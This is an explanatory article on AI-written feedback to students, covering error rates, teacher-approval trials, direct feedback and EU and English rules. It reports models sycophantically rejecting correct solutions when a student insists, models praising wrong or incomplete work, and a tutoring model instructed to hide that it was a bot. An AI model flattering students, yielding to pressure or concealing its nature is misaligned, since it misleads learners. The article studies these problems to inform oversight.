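# Teacher Oversight of AI-Generated Feedback and Student Deference to It

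## How AI feedback reaches students and how it goes wrong

AI-generated feedback is commentary on a student's work written by a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. Universities, schools and software companies now use LLMs to comment on essays, mathematics, program code and exam answers, and students also consult them on their own. Much of the appeal is that a lecturer with 300 first-year students cannot write to each of them about each exercise, so without AI they would often get no individual comments at all. But some of the AI's comments are wrong, and a student who is still learning the subject is poorly equipped to tell which. Teachers, researchers and software makers disagree about who should check them.

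### What feedback is for, and how a model writes it

Formative feedback consists of comments that help a student improve their work or understanding, rather than a final grade. Most research on it starts from a 2007 model by John Hattie and Helen Timperley, which *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) describes. In this model, useful feedback helps students answer three questions: where am I going, how am I doing, and where next? A comment can address the task (that an answer is wrong, and why), the process (a better way to approach similar problems), the student's self-regulation (how to check their own work) or the student as a person, usually through praise. Hattie and Timperley thought praise rarely helps. Hattie's later work adds that students use a comment only if they understand it, can act on it and think it worth the effort.

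For an LLM to comment on a student's work, software has to put the relevant class material in the prompt. Herklotz and colleagues studied StudyLabs, an online platform where statistics students at the University of Munich took a mock exam in January 2024. For each exercise, the platform sent OpenAI's GPT-4 the task, the lecturer's correct answer, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer, along with standing instructions that included using positive, motivating language. GPT-4 then wrote a paragraph to the student. Including the correct answer in the prompt influences the feedback but doesn't guarantee that the two agree.

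Other systems use different inputs. The programming tutor in *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) also receives the student's earlier submissions and the output of the autograder, a program that runs the code against tests. Where no single answer is correct, as in essays, a rubric listing the criteria for good work replaces the correct answer. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, put the marking scheme, grading rules and output format for a computer graphics exam into three files and gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a single instruction to start. The software launched ten copies of the model, gave each one the papers of five or six students, and graded sixty handwritten papers in about 45 minutes.

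### Three routes to the student

Most of the disagreement is over what happens to AI feedback once it is drafted. Under teacher review, a teacher or tutor reads each AI draft and approves, edits or replaces it before the student sees it, as in FeedbackWriter, the system tested in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026). Some teachers come to prefer this arrangement on their own. In *LLM-generated Feedback in Real Classes and Beyond*, Jia, Cui and colleagues emailed comments from an early, much weaker model to 28 project groups in a graduate software course. After reading all the comments, the instructor still considered it risky to send them directly to students and preferred to use them as a first draft.

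Direct feedback reaches the student without a human reading it first, as in the Munich mock exam. Products that give direct feedback can have guardrails, which are instructions and filters that limit what an AI tutor may say, for example by allowing hints but not answers.

A great deal of AI feedback, though, probably comes from a general chatbot that the student consults alone. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) cites annual surveys of UK undergraduates in which the share using generative AI to help with assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 94% in 2026. In a spring 2026 mechanics course at Boston University, 51% of students were using LLMs for coursework at least weekly by the end of the semester. When students consult a chatbot alone, the prompt contains no rubric or model answer unless they paste one in, and the school sets no guardrails. They also choose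 the model, which matters a good deal. At the end of the Boston University course, 84% of students agreed that they could judge whether an AI-generated solution was correct.

### What goes wrong

False statements are the most obvious fault in AI feedback. The Munich study recorded them unusually thoroughly, because a researcher who also marks the real exam read all 2,389 comments, which covered 70 students and 38 exercises. Herklotz and colleagues counted anything that might mislead or confuse a first-year student as an error. They found at least one error in 167 comments (7.0%), even though GPT-4 was given the lecturer's answer each time. Of those 167 comments, 137 were on exercises the student had got wrong. Errors appeared in about 11% of the comments on wrong answers and under 3% of the comments on right ones, so they mostly affected students who needed the feedback.

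They also clustered, with two exercises accounting for 64 of the 167. In one, GPT-4 kept using the figures from an earlier table after the exam had introduced a new one. In the other, a regression variable recorded only whether a household had children (1 for yes, 0 for no), and GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. One such comment sets the variable to 2 and reports a holiday budget of 945.36 euros. The sum as printed comes to 878.64, but 945.36 is the correct result, with the variable set to 1, so checking the result would not have exposed the wrong method.

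Herklotz and colleagues sort the errors by what a student can do about them. Many are easy to spot and mainly annoying. For example, ten students correctly wrote that each extra euro of household income goes with 0.3021 euros more spent on holidays. GPT-4 marked them wrong, very likely because the lecturer's answer was "30 cents". In another case, feedback on an exercise about cats and dogs mentioned birds and fish.

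The researchers worry more about well-phrased explanations of false ideas. Their example involves correlation coefficients, which measure how closely two variables move together. Pearson's coefficient needs metric variables, such as height or income. Spearman's uses ranks, so it also suits ordinal variables, which have an order but no fixed distances between values, such as school grades or answers running from "disagree" to "agree". In six comments, GPT-4 described both coefficients as suitable only for continuous variables. A student who believed this would reject Spearman's coefficient for ordinal variables, where it is appropriate. Eight more comments did not clearly distinguish ordinal variables from nominal ones, whose categories have no order.

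Six and eight are small numbers compared with the 34 comments that used the wrong table. But the student whose 0.3021 euros was marked as a mistake can see the figure on the screen and object. A beginner would see nothing odd in the Spearman comment, and students are not used to getting false information from their own course. Herklotz and colleagues don't give totals for the errors students could spot and those they couldn't, so we can't tell how much of the 7% was harmless.

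AI feedback can also do harm, less visibly, by praising wrong work. Of the 276 Munich comments that the researchers analysed line by line, 68% contained personal praise, some of it for incomplete answers. The platform's instruction to stay positive must be part of the cause, but the pattern is not limited to that platform. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026), researchers asked seven LLMs, including GPT-4o, for general feedback, as a busy teacher might. All 35 texts from each model contained praise, but at most five per model pointed out errors. A different prompt would probably have produced more criticism. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) reports that instructors' comments grew warmer as students' grades rose, while the LLMs' comments stayed mildly positive at every grade, so weak students could not tell from the tone how well they were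 doing.

A model can also approve a right answer that rests on wrong reasoning. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, describe a pupil who works out (−8) − (−5) by saying that 8 minus 5 is 3 and, since there are negatives, the answer is −3. That answer is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. Software that checks only the result will mark the first answer correct, and the misunderstanding will remain. AlGhamdi saw a similar problem on exam papers, where Claude sometimes gave credit for a keyword without any sign that the student understood the concept.

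AI feedback can also miss the student's actual mistake. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) had four commercial models reply to students in recorded tutoring dialogues and used another model to score the replies. The tutoring models did well at recognising that there was a mistake (91.5% to 100%) and worse at locating it (72.5% to 78%), and only 46.5% to 63.5% of the replies made clear what the student should do next. Because a model did the scoring, the gaps between these scores are more trustworthy than the exact values. In feedback on writing, the same fault appears as advice that would fit almost any draft. In *Boundary Conditions for LLM-Generated Feedback in Primary Writing*, Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026) asked four English specialists to compare GPT-4 Turbo's comments on Year 5 stories and persuasive texts with those of human tutors, without knowing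 which were which. The specialists often found the AI comments about as clear as the tutors', but generic, focused on the surface of the text and occasionally inconsistent with what the child had written.

Unless instructed otherwise, a model often tells the student the solution too early, leaving the student nothing to work out. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) lists this, along with incorrect feedback, as a standard weakness of plainly prompted tutors. The checklist in *The Missing Evaluation Axis* has separate entries for revealing the correct answer and revealing an incorrect one, since a tutor that reveals an incorrect answer both gives an answer away and misinforms the student.

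Feedback can be too detailed even when it is accurate. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) argues that a submission with several real errors may need a comment on only the most fundamental one, because a slip of the pen should not get as much space as a conceptual error. It also argues that a system should admit when it cannot tell whether a solution is correct. The length of feedback depends heavily on the set-up. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, LLM comments averaged under 30 words, while instructors' comments averaged 59. In Munich, students who gave the same incomplete answer to one multiple-choice question received anything from a short correction to a full set of definitions, apparently by chance.

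### How often current models err

Early results were poor. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a study of GPT-3.5 in which 15 of 30 explanations of faulty student code contained an incorrect statement. Models have improved a lot since, and one of the better recent figures comes from an April 2026 exam that students answered by hand in a mixture of Arabic and English. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, checked 400 of Claude's comments and judged 95.0% accurate, 3.2% partly accurate and 1.8% wrong.

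One question, which asked for a drawing, produced 20 of the 400 comments but 12 of the 20 faulty ones. Among comments on drawings that had lost marks, only three of eleven (27%) were accurate. On everything else the fault rate was about 2%, and a single comment was flatly wrong. These are one person's judgments on twenty students' papers, and the Munich researchers used a broader definition of error, so the difference between their 7% and the 5% here can't be taken as two years of progress.

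Apostolakis and colleagues tested thirteen models, including several of the strongest available in autumn 2026, on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up roofs and bridges. The models solved between 64.5% and 97.0% of the problems. The researchers then gave them student solutions, each with one deliberately planted error. The models recognised the work as wrong and identified the faulty step in 90.4% to 100% of cases. The solutions were typed in numbered steps with only one error each, and the researchers treat the result as an upper bound on performance on real homework.

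The models differed widely on another test. Apostolakis and colleagues submitted flawless solutions along with a message from a student who insisted that the work was wrong and that friends, professor and textbook all disagreed with it. They counted only the problems that a model had already solved by itself. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution in 1.6% of these cases, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 50.0%. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Skill at the subject only weakly predicts it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second at solving the problems but seventh at standing by correct work. The researchers did not test the same solutions with a neutral question, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault rather than sycophancy.

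Greater vigilance also has drawbacks. On real pupils' answers to mathematics questions, Imran and Bulathwela found that Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of the cases in which a right answer rested on a misconception. But such cases make up only about 1.6% of all answers, so in a batch of 1,000 the model would correctly flag about 13 and wrongly flag nearly 60 whose reasoning was sound. In *StudentBench* (2026), students disputed GPT-5.4 mini's answers to about 11% of the quantitative practice problems they attempted. Nobody verified those complaints, so the figure reflects how often students objected more than how often the model was wrong.

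A chatbot with no model answer in its prompt may guess when it doesn't know the answer to a student's question. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, includes a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. A model that accurate would give a wrong answer to about one question in ten if its hallucination rate were 50%, and to fewer than one in a hundred if it were 4%. Leading models differ by about this much. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September on the previous version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026), down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test doesn't use homework questions, and the rates don't directly measure the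 quality of comments on student work, but they are relevant to how often a student will receive a confident guess.

### Deference and reliance

Whether these errors do harm depends on the reader. Deference is accepting a claim because of its source, without weighing the reasons for it. It is often sensible, and beginners could hardly learn without it, but it also leads them to accept errors. In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 studies, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) warn that students who come to see an LLM as an authority may stop questioning what it writes. Fluent, confident wording encourages this because readers can mistake it for a sign of accuracy. Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's suggestion replace one's own checking, can affect the teacher who approves draft feedback as much as the student who reads it.

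Over-reliance means following AI output when it is wrong, as when a student abandons Spearman's coefficient because of incorrect feedback from GPT-4. Under-reliance means rejecting output when it is right, as when a student ignores every later comment after the 30-cent incident. Both terms depend on whether the output is correct, but deference does not. A student who accepts a correct comment without following the reasoning has relied on it appropriately but has still deferred, and may do no better on the next problem.

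People disagree about who should check AI feedback. Some think a teacher should read and approve every comment before the student sees it. Others would send feedback straight to students and rely on guardrails and monitoring software, arguing that many students would otherwise get no feedback at all. Others want students to check the comments themselves, because learning to judge claims is part of their education. Still others oppose AI feedback altogether because they think people should be the ones to respond to students' work.

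## The case for a teacher approving each message

In the Munich mock exam, a researcher read all of GPT-4's comments and identified the faulty ones, but only after the students had received them. Supporters of teacher review want this check done before students see the comments, so that a teacher can delete errors like the one about Spearman's coefficient before a first-year student believes them.

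### Why read it first

Beginners seldom notice a false explanation, and a teacher who never saw the message has no reason to bring it up. Any later correction depends on luck, such as the student repeating the false idea in class. A teacher who approves each message in advance can catch the error before the student sees it, provided the teacher reads attentively. Approval also lets one person see many comments on the same exercise. Somebody approving the Munich comments one by one would probably have noticed after a handful that GPT-4 was using the wrong table, and could have fixed the prompt for everyone else.

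An accurate comment can also be the wrong one to send. A teacher may know things that are mostly missing from the AI's prompt, such as that a student missed last week's classes, gives up after three questions in a row, or explained this point yesterday and has merely slipped.

Approval also makes a teacher accountable for each comment. A student who disagrees with feedback sent under a teacher's name knows whom to ask, and the teacher can change the comment or the grade. A student can argue with a chatbot too, but no one in that exchange has a duty to correct the feedback, and the school may never learn of the dispute.

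The case for approval depends on reviewers knowing better than the model and actually reading what they approve, which experiments with planted errors can test. It also assumes that review improves messages enough to justify delaying them. The cleanest test would send some students the AI's messages without review and others the same messages after approval, but none of the trials below did that. They mostly compare supervised AI with people working alone, so they are much better evidence of whether the combination produces good feedback than of what the reviewer contributes. The people who built each system also helped run its trial.

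### Approving comments on essays

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* describes FeedbackWriter, a system from the University of Michigan, where students in an introductory economics course write short analytical essays, get comments from a teaching assistant and hand in a revised draft. Before building it, the researchers watched five experienced assistants at work. The assistants took the rubric one item at a time, finding the relevant sentences, deciding whether they were good enough and then writing a comment. Several realised during these sessions that they had overlooked something the first time. They also interpreted the rubric differently. For an item requiring a thoughtful, well-reasoned solution, one assistant wanted an explanation of why the solution would work, while another accepted an answer that simply named one.

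The software follows the same routine, using GPT-4o. For each rubric item, it first prompts the model to find every sentence in which the student tries to address that item, and highlights those sentences in the essay. It then prompts the model to judge whether the student has met the requirement. The model must write its reasons before its verdict, and may answer yes only if every required element is present and correct. Finally, the model drafts a comment, which is praise if the student has met the requirement and otherwise a question that points to the gap without giving the answer. In one assignment, about the market for almond milk after consumers had turned to oat milk, a rubric item required students to identify the two as substitutes in consumption. For a student who had written only about oat milk, the model drafted a question about how consumers choose between almond milk and its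 alternatives.

The assistant sees all this beside the essay and can change any of it. Flipping a verdict swaps the praise for a criticism, or the reverse. Next to the AI's comment is a ready-made one from earlier semesters, supplied by the instructor. The box for the final comment starts out empty, and the student gets no comment until the assistant clicks on one of the two suggestions or types something. The researchers left the box empty to discourage over-reliance. If the AI's text were already in it, an assistant who did nothing would be sending that text.

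They also had to rewrite the rubrics. "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" was clear enough to assistants who knew the course, but a model could take it to mean almost anything. In the new version, the model was to look for an explanation of why deadweight loss (the benefit lost when a policy pushes a market away from its efficient level) exists and a mention that it is quite large in this case.

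The trial ran from January to April 2025 with 354 students and 11 assistants. Each assistant handled one section of the course, and together they commented on 1,366 essays. The researchers randomly split the assistants into two groups. For the first assignment, one group had the AI suggestions and the other had the same screen, rubrics and old comments without any AI. The groups swapped for the second assignment, so every student and assistant experienced both conditions, which partly makes up for the small number of assistants. The assistants were an unusually strong group. All had earned an A or A+ in the course and taken a semester of training in giving feedback.

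Students whose assistants had AI suggestions improved their drafts by an average of 23 percentage points, compared with 17 for the others. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft, the assignment, the student and the assistant, the researchers estimated the advantage at 5 points, or about two extra rubric items. They report this as a Cohen's d of 0.50, or half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), and compare it to moving a student from the 50th to the 70th percentile. The raw figures look more modest, as final drafts averaged 69% with AI and 67% without, and the difference in improvement was a little under 0.4 standard deviations.

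GPT-4o also did the scoring, using the same rubric and procedure that had produced the suggestions. The researchers' reasons were that the assistants' own grades varied a lot from person to person, and that an expert who spent more than 13 hours reviewing sixty essays agreed with 84.6% of the model's verdicts. Still, a system that tells students which rubric items they are missing is likely to raise a score that counts rubric items, whether or not the students understand more economics.

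An optional quiz tested students' understanding the day after the final deadline. Graders marked it by hand without knowing which feedback each student had received. Students averaged 59% after AI-assisted comments and 56% after purely human ones, and the adjusted analysis found no difference. The researchers suggest that one revision gives students only one chance to practise each idea, which is too little practice to affect quiz scores. That may be right, but we would also expect this result if the comments mostly helped students complete a checklist.

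The assistants corrected 11.3% of the model's verdicts, which Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026) reports as 12%. The researchers cite that share as evidence of the risk in sending AI feedback unread. A verdict can be wrong just by being too strict or too lenient, so the share isn't a rate of false statements. For example, the model often accepted "substitutes" where the instructors wanted "substitutes in consumption".

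The corrections also fell from more than four per essay on the first assignment to fewer than one on the second. The researchers credit clearer rubrics. Growing complacency is an unlikely explanation, because the assistants who had AI suggestions for the second assignment were using them for the first time, although one group may have been less thorough than the other. If the rubrics do explain the drop, the early corrections were useful mainly for finding unclear instructions. That would support having a person read the output at the start, but weaken the case for reading all of it forever.

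The expert disagreed with 15.4% of the model's verdicts, while the assistants overturned 11.3%. One person's reading of sixty essays can't show that the assistants were missing errors, but it suggests that their correction rate shouldn't be taken as the model's error rate.

About half of the 6,121 comments written with FeedbackWriter began as AI suggestions, and another 22% came from the stock of old comments. The assistants edited the AI's suggestions to tell students where in the essay to look, and added hints when the model's question seemed too vague to help. When several AI comments came from one misunderstanding, such as confusing demand with quantity demanded, some assistants replaced them with one comment about it. They also cut explanations, because busy students skip long comments. Even so, students received 286 words of feedback per essay with AI and 157 without.

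Assistants also said the model caught mistakes that they had missed, and they were glad that it tended to be strict. They found it easy to dismiss an unfair criticism, but if the model wrongly approved a passage, one of them said, "I might skip over something". An AI that is too lenient is therefore more dangerous under teacher review than one that is too harsh, because reviewers focus on what the model has flagged.

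Students revised better when their assistants had adopted more of the AI's criticisms, but the researchers found no such link for old comments or for the extra comments that assistants wrote themselves. The effect was small, and it doesn't establish cause because the assistants chose how many suggestions to adopt. Still, most of the benefit may have come from the AI's drafts rather than the assistants' review. The researchers call for a direct comparison with unreviewed AI feedback, especially since the assistants saved no time.

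### Approving messages in a live conversation

Comments on an essay can wait a few days, but a 13-year-old stuck on a question in a maths lesson needs a reply during the lesson. The reviewer therefore has to read the reply and decide whether to approve it while the student waits. Eedi, a London company, runs a maths platform whose multiple-choice questions match each wrong answer to a known misconception. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial on that platform with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools.

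Students in the control group who got a question wrong saw a pre-written hint about the misconception. Other students who got one wrong entered a text chat with either a human tutor working alone or a human tutor supervising LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching. The platform chose between the two at random for each chat. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers and did both jobs. When supervising, they had to revise each of LearnLM's drafts until they would be satisfied to send it themselves.

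Students saw the same screen either way. They learned when they consented to the trial that tutors might use AI, but LearnLM's standing instructions were to use a tutor's name and not to reveal that it was a bot. One of the sample replies for rude students included a reminder that they were speaking to a real person. That was nearly true because a tutor approved every message, but it would be a lie if no tutor did.

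Tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted unchanged, or 76.4% if we include changes of one or two characters, which nearly always deleted or altered an emoji. The most common reason for editing was pace, at 44.3% of edits. LearnLM had instructions to ask questions and not give answers, and it tended to keep asking after a student had understood the point or lost patience. One tutor described children who knew they had the answer and wanted to leave while the model was still asking questions. Another 19.5% of the edits adjusted the tone. LearnLM also had no record of earlier sessions, and a tutor missed being able to greet a student she had already helped twice.

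The team reports no harmful messages and only five factual errors, or 0.1% of the drafts. But those five came from a review of the messages that tutors had edited or rewritten, so the count excludes any false statement that a tutor approved without noticing. The task was also easy to get right, because LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the correct answer and the likely misconception. The team warns that the result is weak evidence about subjects such as history or literature, where answers are open to interpretation.

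So the tutors were mostly deciding when to stop asking questions and how to sound, rather than correcting facts. This fits the argument that a teacher knows things about the student that the model doesn't. But these tutors worked remotely and were not the students' own teachers. Most of what they knew about a student came from the chat, so a better model might pick up the same signs of impatience.

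On learning, supervised LearnLM did about as well as human tutors on the immediate measures and somewhat better on the next topic:

| Share of students who... | Hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrected their answer at the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

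The last row shows transfer, meaning success on a new problem without help. The advantage over human tutors is 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range, given the data and the statistical model. The interval includes zero, so there may be no advantage, although the team puts the probability of some advantage at 93.6%. The comparison may also understate the difference, because tutors said they had picked up new ways of questioning from LearnLM and could have used them in their own sessions. In *Launched* (2026), which announces a follow-up, Eedi calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions".

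The first trial switched students between human and AI sessions, so it could not show what happens to a student who works with one kind of tutor for months. Results from a follow-up trial are now available. According to its registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each student would stay in one of four groups throughout, and the main outcome would be Star Maths, a standardised test that Eedi did not write. One group got Eedi's usual practice material and one got a human tutor. The other two chatted with an AI whose every message a tutor approved, and in one of those groups the AI also received a summary of the student's past misconceptions and work habits.

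*5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (The 74, 2026) reports that 1,179 students in ten UK schools took part in the study for one lesson a week between April and July 2026. On similar follow-up questions, the success rate was 56% to 58% among students who had any kind of tutoring and 43% among those given the usual material. AI and human tutors produced about equal results. The AI's apparent lead in the first trial did not reappear, but that lead was on a new topic, which is a harder test than a similar question straight afterwards.

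After ten weeks, students with either kind of tutoring scored no higher on Star Maths than students who only had practice material. Students with human tutors did slightly worse than the rest, probably because they had covered less material. Girls seemed to benefit from both AI and human tutoring, while boys may have done worse with it. Nobody had predicted this pattern, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

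A null result here rules out a large effect more firmly than a small one. Before the trial, Eedi Labs calculated a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between the two AI groups, which were the largest. The number of students then fell from the 1,525 announced at the launch to the 916 who sat both tests. Ten lessons of about half an hour also gave students little time to improve their scores on a broad maths test.

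Giving the AI a summary of each student's history did not really improve outcomes. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, thinks the AI already had what it needed because it knew the misconception behind each wrong answer. If she is right, some of what teachers know about their students may matter less in a short maths chat than supporters of approval suppose. But tutors approved the AI's messages whether or not it had the summaries, and they may have supplied the missing context themselves.

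Groot of Eedi told The 74 that having expert tutors monitor the AI is expensive and "not a scalable solution". In September 2026 the company began a trial with more than 15,000 students in which the AI talks to them directly and humans step in only if a conversation goes wrong. *Bridging the Gap*, the registration of an Eedi trial that runs until June 2027, again lists Star Maths as a main outcome.

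### When the tutor is the weaker partner

The reviewers at Michigan and Eedi were good at the subject and at teaching it, but many tutors aren't. The argument for approval changes when the person approving may know less than the software about how to respond. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested that situation between March and May 2024, with 783 tutors at a chat-based tutoring company and 1,013 children in grades 3 to 6 of a southern US school district. Most of the children came from low-income families, and all had been performing below grade level in maths.

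Tutor CoPilot drafts replies only when the tutor presses a button. It then removes names from the recent conversation, sends it to a language model with instructions based on how experienced teachers reason about mistakes, and shows three possible replies. Each follows a teaching strategy, such as asking the child to explain a step. The tutor can pick one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* contrasts this with LearnLM, which gave the tutor a single draft to approve or change. Choosing among three replies at least requires the tutor to compare them, whereas a single good-looking draft is easy to approve without much thought. No trial has compared the two designs, so it is not known whether offering a choice makes tutors more careful.

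The researchers randomly gave half of the tutors access to the tool. Children passed the short test at the end of a lesson in 66% of sessions with those tutors, compared with 62% with the others. Among the lowest-rated tutors the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, and among the least experienced from 61% to 68%. With the tool, weaker tutors' students did at least as well as stronger tutors' students without it, while the strongest tutors gained little. Tutors with access asked children to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave less generic encouragement. They used the tool sparingly, clicking it roughly 2,000 times in 2,014 sessions.

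Scores on the end-of-year maths test did not improve significantly. The trial was poorly suited to detecting a change because it ran for only seven weeks and the platform matched children with whichever tutor was free, so a child might have a tutor with the tool one day and one without it the next. As in the other trials, the clear gains were on measures taken soon after the help.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that AI support can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. This supports keeping a person in the conversation, but it undermines one of the reasons for doing so. Much of the expertise here came from the machine, whereas supporters of approval assume that the person supplies it. The tutors who gained the most from the suggestions were also presumably the least able to recognise a bad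 one. Tutors did still contribute, saying in interviews that they had to simplify some suggestions that were "too smart" for the children.

We may not learn much more about this soon. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) reports that the number of studies with strong causal evidence rose from 20 in the March review to 52 in November, with the fastest growth in studies of AI that students use themselves.

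### What laws and exam rules require

Lawmakers and exam authorities often assume that a person will check the AI's output before it reaches the student, although their rules deal more with marks than with comments. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes as "high-risk" any AI system intended to evaluate learning outcomes in education, including when the results are used to steer a student's learning. These systems are legal but carry extra duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Software that decides whether a student has met each item on a rubric and then tells the student what to work on seems to fit the description. A general chatbot that a student consults alone probably doesn't, since its maker did not intend it for that purpose.

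Article 6 exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for an assessment that a person then makes. A company selling a tool like FeedbackWriter might argue that its drafts are preparation of this kind, so having a teacher approve each one would reduce its legal duties. Regulators could reply that the tool's verdicts have a real influence on the outcome, since assistants keep them nearly nine times out of ten. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption, which could matter for AI tutors that build a record of each student's habits.

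Article 14, on human oversight, does not require anyone to approve each output. Makers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A good dashboard might let a teacher do this without reading every message first. But overseers must also be in a position to remain aware of automation bias, so a teacher who clicks "approve" four hundred times in an evening may not be providing effective oversight. Under Article 26, the school or university using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

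None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for educational systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), it postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery and toys.

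England is outside the Act and relies on guidance and exam regulation. Under the Department for Education's policy paper on generative AI, the person who produces a document and their school are responsible for its quality, whatever tools were used. The department's June 2025 training materials allow AI marking of low-stakes work, such as quizzes and homework, as long as the teacher checks the results. This comes close to teacher review, though teachers decide how closely to check.

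The rules are stricter where a mark counts towards a qualification. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, said in its 2024 approach to regulating AI that an exam board using AI as the only marker of students' work would break its rules, which require human judgment. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main exam boards, applies the same principle to coursework that teachers mark. Its 2025 guidance on AI in assessments lets teachers use an AI tool as an aid, but they must still review the work themselves and remain responsible for the mark.

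The council's coursework instructions also limit what teachers may say about a draft. Teachers may give general advice, but if they give detailed, specific advice on how to meet the marking criteria, they must record it and take it into account in the mark. The comments that made FeedbackWriter useful in Michigan, one for each unmet rubric item, could easily count as detailed, specific advice, and a teacher approving them would have to recognize when they do.

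## The case for sending AI feedback straight to students

The trials of teacher approval relied on people an ordinary classroom doesn't have. Eedi brought in 17 tutors to review messages, and the Michigan assistants read essays outside class. Supporters of direct feedback think a teacher alone with thirty students can't do the same, and that requiring approval would leave most students with late comments or none. They would rather restrict what the AI can say, keep records and have the teacher step in where needed, much as a teacher supervises group work without hearing every conversation.

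### Feedback during the work

Feedback helps most while the student can still act on it. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025), in *AI as a Teaching Partner*, describe a seven-week pilot of Colleague AI, a classroom platform, with 21 teachers and more than 600 students in Washington State. An English teacher in the pilot normally took two to three weeks to return essays, and a programming teacher took three or four days. After three weeks the class is on another topic, and few students remember why they wrote what they did. Asking teachers to work faster is unlikely to solve this. Hyland (2025), in *EFL teachers and feedback fatigue*, reports that many language teachers are already exhausted by growing classes and pressure for more detailed and personal comments.

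Some evidence from a live programming course supports the argument about timing. *It's Complicated* (2026) examined whether students who got LLM comments on one attempt did better on the next. In the first period of the course, the odds of a correct next submission were about 29% higher after a comment on a single issue and about 52% higher after a diagnostic comment. These are associations, and students who received comments may have differed in other ways. Success also varied more between exercises than between students.

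*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* summarises a randomised trial in which 459 tenth-graders wrote argumentative essays in English as a foreign language, then revised them with either LLM comments or only general advice on revising. Students who got the LLM comments revised their essays better, by 0.19 standard deviations. This gain is small, but the comments took teachers almost no time. The students also found the comments far more useful than the general advice (by 1.19 standard deviations) and felt more motivated for future writing tasks (by 0.36).

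Students' enthusiasm for AI feedback may fade with repeated use. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) analysed 2,988 appraisals by 283 Estonian undergraduates, who used an AI tool of their choice with the same prompt all semester. The students found the feedback helpful more often than not. About a tenth thought it unhelpful, and that share grew towards the end of the semester.

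### What one teacher can read

If each of 30 students received 12 messages from an AI tutor in a 50-minute lesson, a teacher who reviewed all 360 would have a little over 8 seconds for each. An adult reads about 30 words in that time. The teacher would also have to look at the student's work, judge whether the message suits it and perhaps rewrite it, and would have no time left to teach.

A tutor who approves AI feedback can support several students at once. In the first Eedi trial, 82.4% of the tutors named this as the AI's most useful feature. But those tutors had no classroom to manage. A school that wanted the same arrangement for every maths lesson would have to pay for it, and the money might be better spent elsewhere.

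When feedback goes straight to students, most of the checking therefore happens at other times. Guardrails limit the messages in advance, teachers can be alerted during a conversation, and someone can look for problems in logs and samples afterwards.

Eedi says its tutor in the second trial does not take general questions. It starts a conversation only when a student gets a diagnostic question wrong, keeps to the concept behind that question and then returns the student to the lesson. Eedi chose this design partly because of a trial in Turkey in which students with an unrestricted chatbot did better while practising but, once it was taken away, did worse than students who had never had one.

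These guardrails control the type of help better than its accuracy. Telling a model to give hints instead of answers doesn't prevent it from giving false hints. Supplying the correct answer helps, but in Munich, GPT-4 had the lecturer's answers and still made errors in 7% of its comments.

The first Eedi trial had a much lower error rate, and Stanford SCALE says the results suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool on its own. But the trial didn't test AI on its own, because a tutor checked every message. If the software had sent its drafts directly, students would have received the 926 that tutors edited or rewrote, though most of these were probably irritating rather than false.

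### How much a sample can reveal

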